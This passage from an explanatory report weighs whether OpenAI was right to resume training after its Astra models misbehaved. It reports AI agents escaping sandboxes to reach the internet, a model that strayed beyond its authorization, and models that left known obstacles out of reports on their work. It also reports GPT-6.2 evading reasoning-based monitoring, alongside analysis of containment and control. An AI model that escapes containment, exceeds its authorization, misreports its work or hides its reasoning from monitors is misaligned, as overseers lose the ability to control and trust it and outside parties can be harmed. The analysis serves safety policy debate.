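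OpenAI also cancelled a release. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model didn't meet the company's safety standards. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. In that statement, OpenAI described symptoms without explaining what caused them.

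Withholding a model from release is very effective containment for the public, because an unreleased model can't harm customers. But it doesn't protect against failures during training or internal use, where the July and September incidents happened, or ensure that the next model is better.

OpenAI released that next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The blogger thezvi quotes its system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 performed similarly to the previous release, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar problem. The system card compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, so the results don't show whether GPT-6.2 is better or worse than the cancelled version.

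### Resuming work or waiting for an explanation

OpenAI resumed training behind stronger barriers, without a complete explanation of its models' behavior. The best argument for this is that developers may never find one. Anthropic searched for a training cause after its own incidents and found no single one. A total halt would also stop some of the experiments that could provide the explanation, because developers need to train models to test a suspected cause.

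Stronger containment also works even when nobody has identified the cause. An agent without a route to the internet can't attack an outside company, whether a faulty reward, an impossible task or a message from another agent prompts it to try. OpenAI can test the barriers within days by attacking them. In the August post-mortem, it warned that other companies' models, including open ones, will soon have similar abilities. If so, a long pause at one company would do little to reduce risk elsewhere, and work on defences would become more urgent.

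The case for waiting rests largely on what happened when OpenAI resumed too early. In July, its repairs held for about a day. In August it strengthened its defences, but in September another model reached the internet. Each repair may have been sensible, but the agents needed only one route that the engineers had missed. Even if testers attack the defences and find no way out, a more capable model may find one later.

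Continued training can also make the problem worse. If a faulty reward encourages agents to probe their surroundings, more training inside the barrier strengthens that habit. The developer then has to contain a model that is more capable and more inclined to escape.

Monitoring may not fill the gap. It relies partly on what models write in their reasoning, and GPT-6.2 Astra evaded this kind of monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, according to the system card quoted by thezvi. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that sandboxes, the isolated computers in which models run, are not enough by themselves for highly capable models, so the company combines them with monitoring, training and other controls. But a model that can escape a sandbox and hide its actions could defeat two of these protections.

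Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks companies should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety requirements, either by choice or because they have to. This standard doesn't depend on a fixed date. Axios also notes that, because of market pressure, nothing guarantees companies will meet it. Whether a pause of two weeks or 11 days is long enough depends on which tests the developer had to pass before restarting, and whether anyone outside the company could check the results.

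The two positions are easier to reconcile if the developer decides separately about each increase in access. It can resume small training runs on computers with no internet connection, provided it has removed the broken tasks and rewards it already suspects. It could also use these runs to test whether the broken tasks were a cause, through an ablation. Before it gives the model internet access, it should have evidence that the tendency itself has become rarer, in new situations as well as in copies of the July test. OpenAI already requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers.
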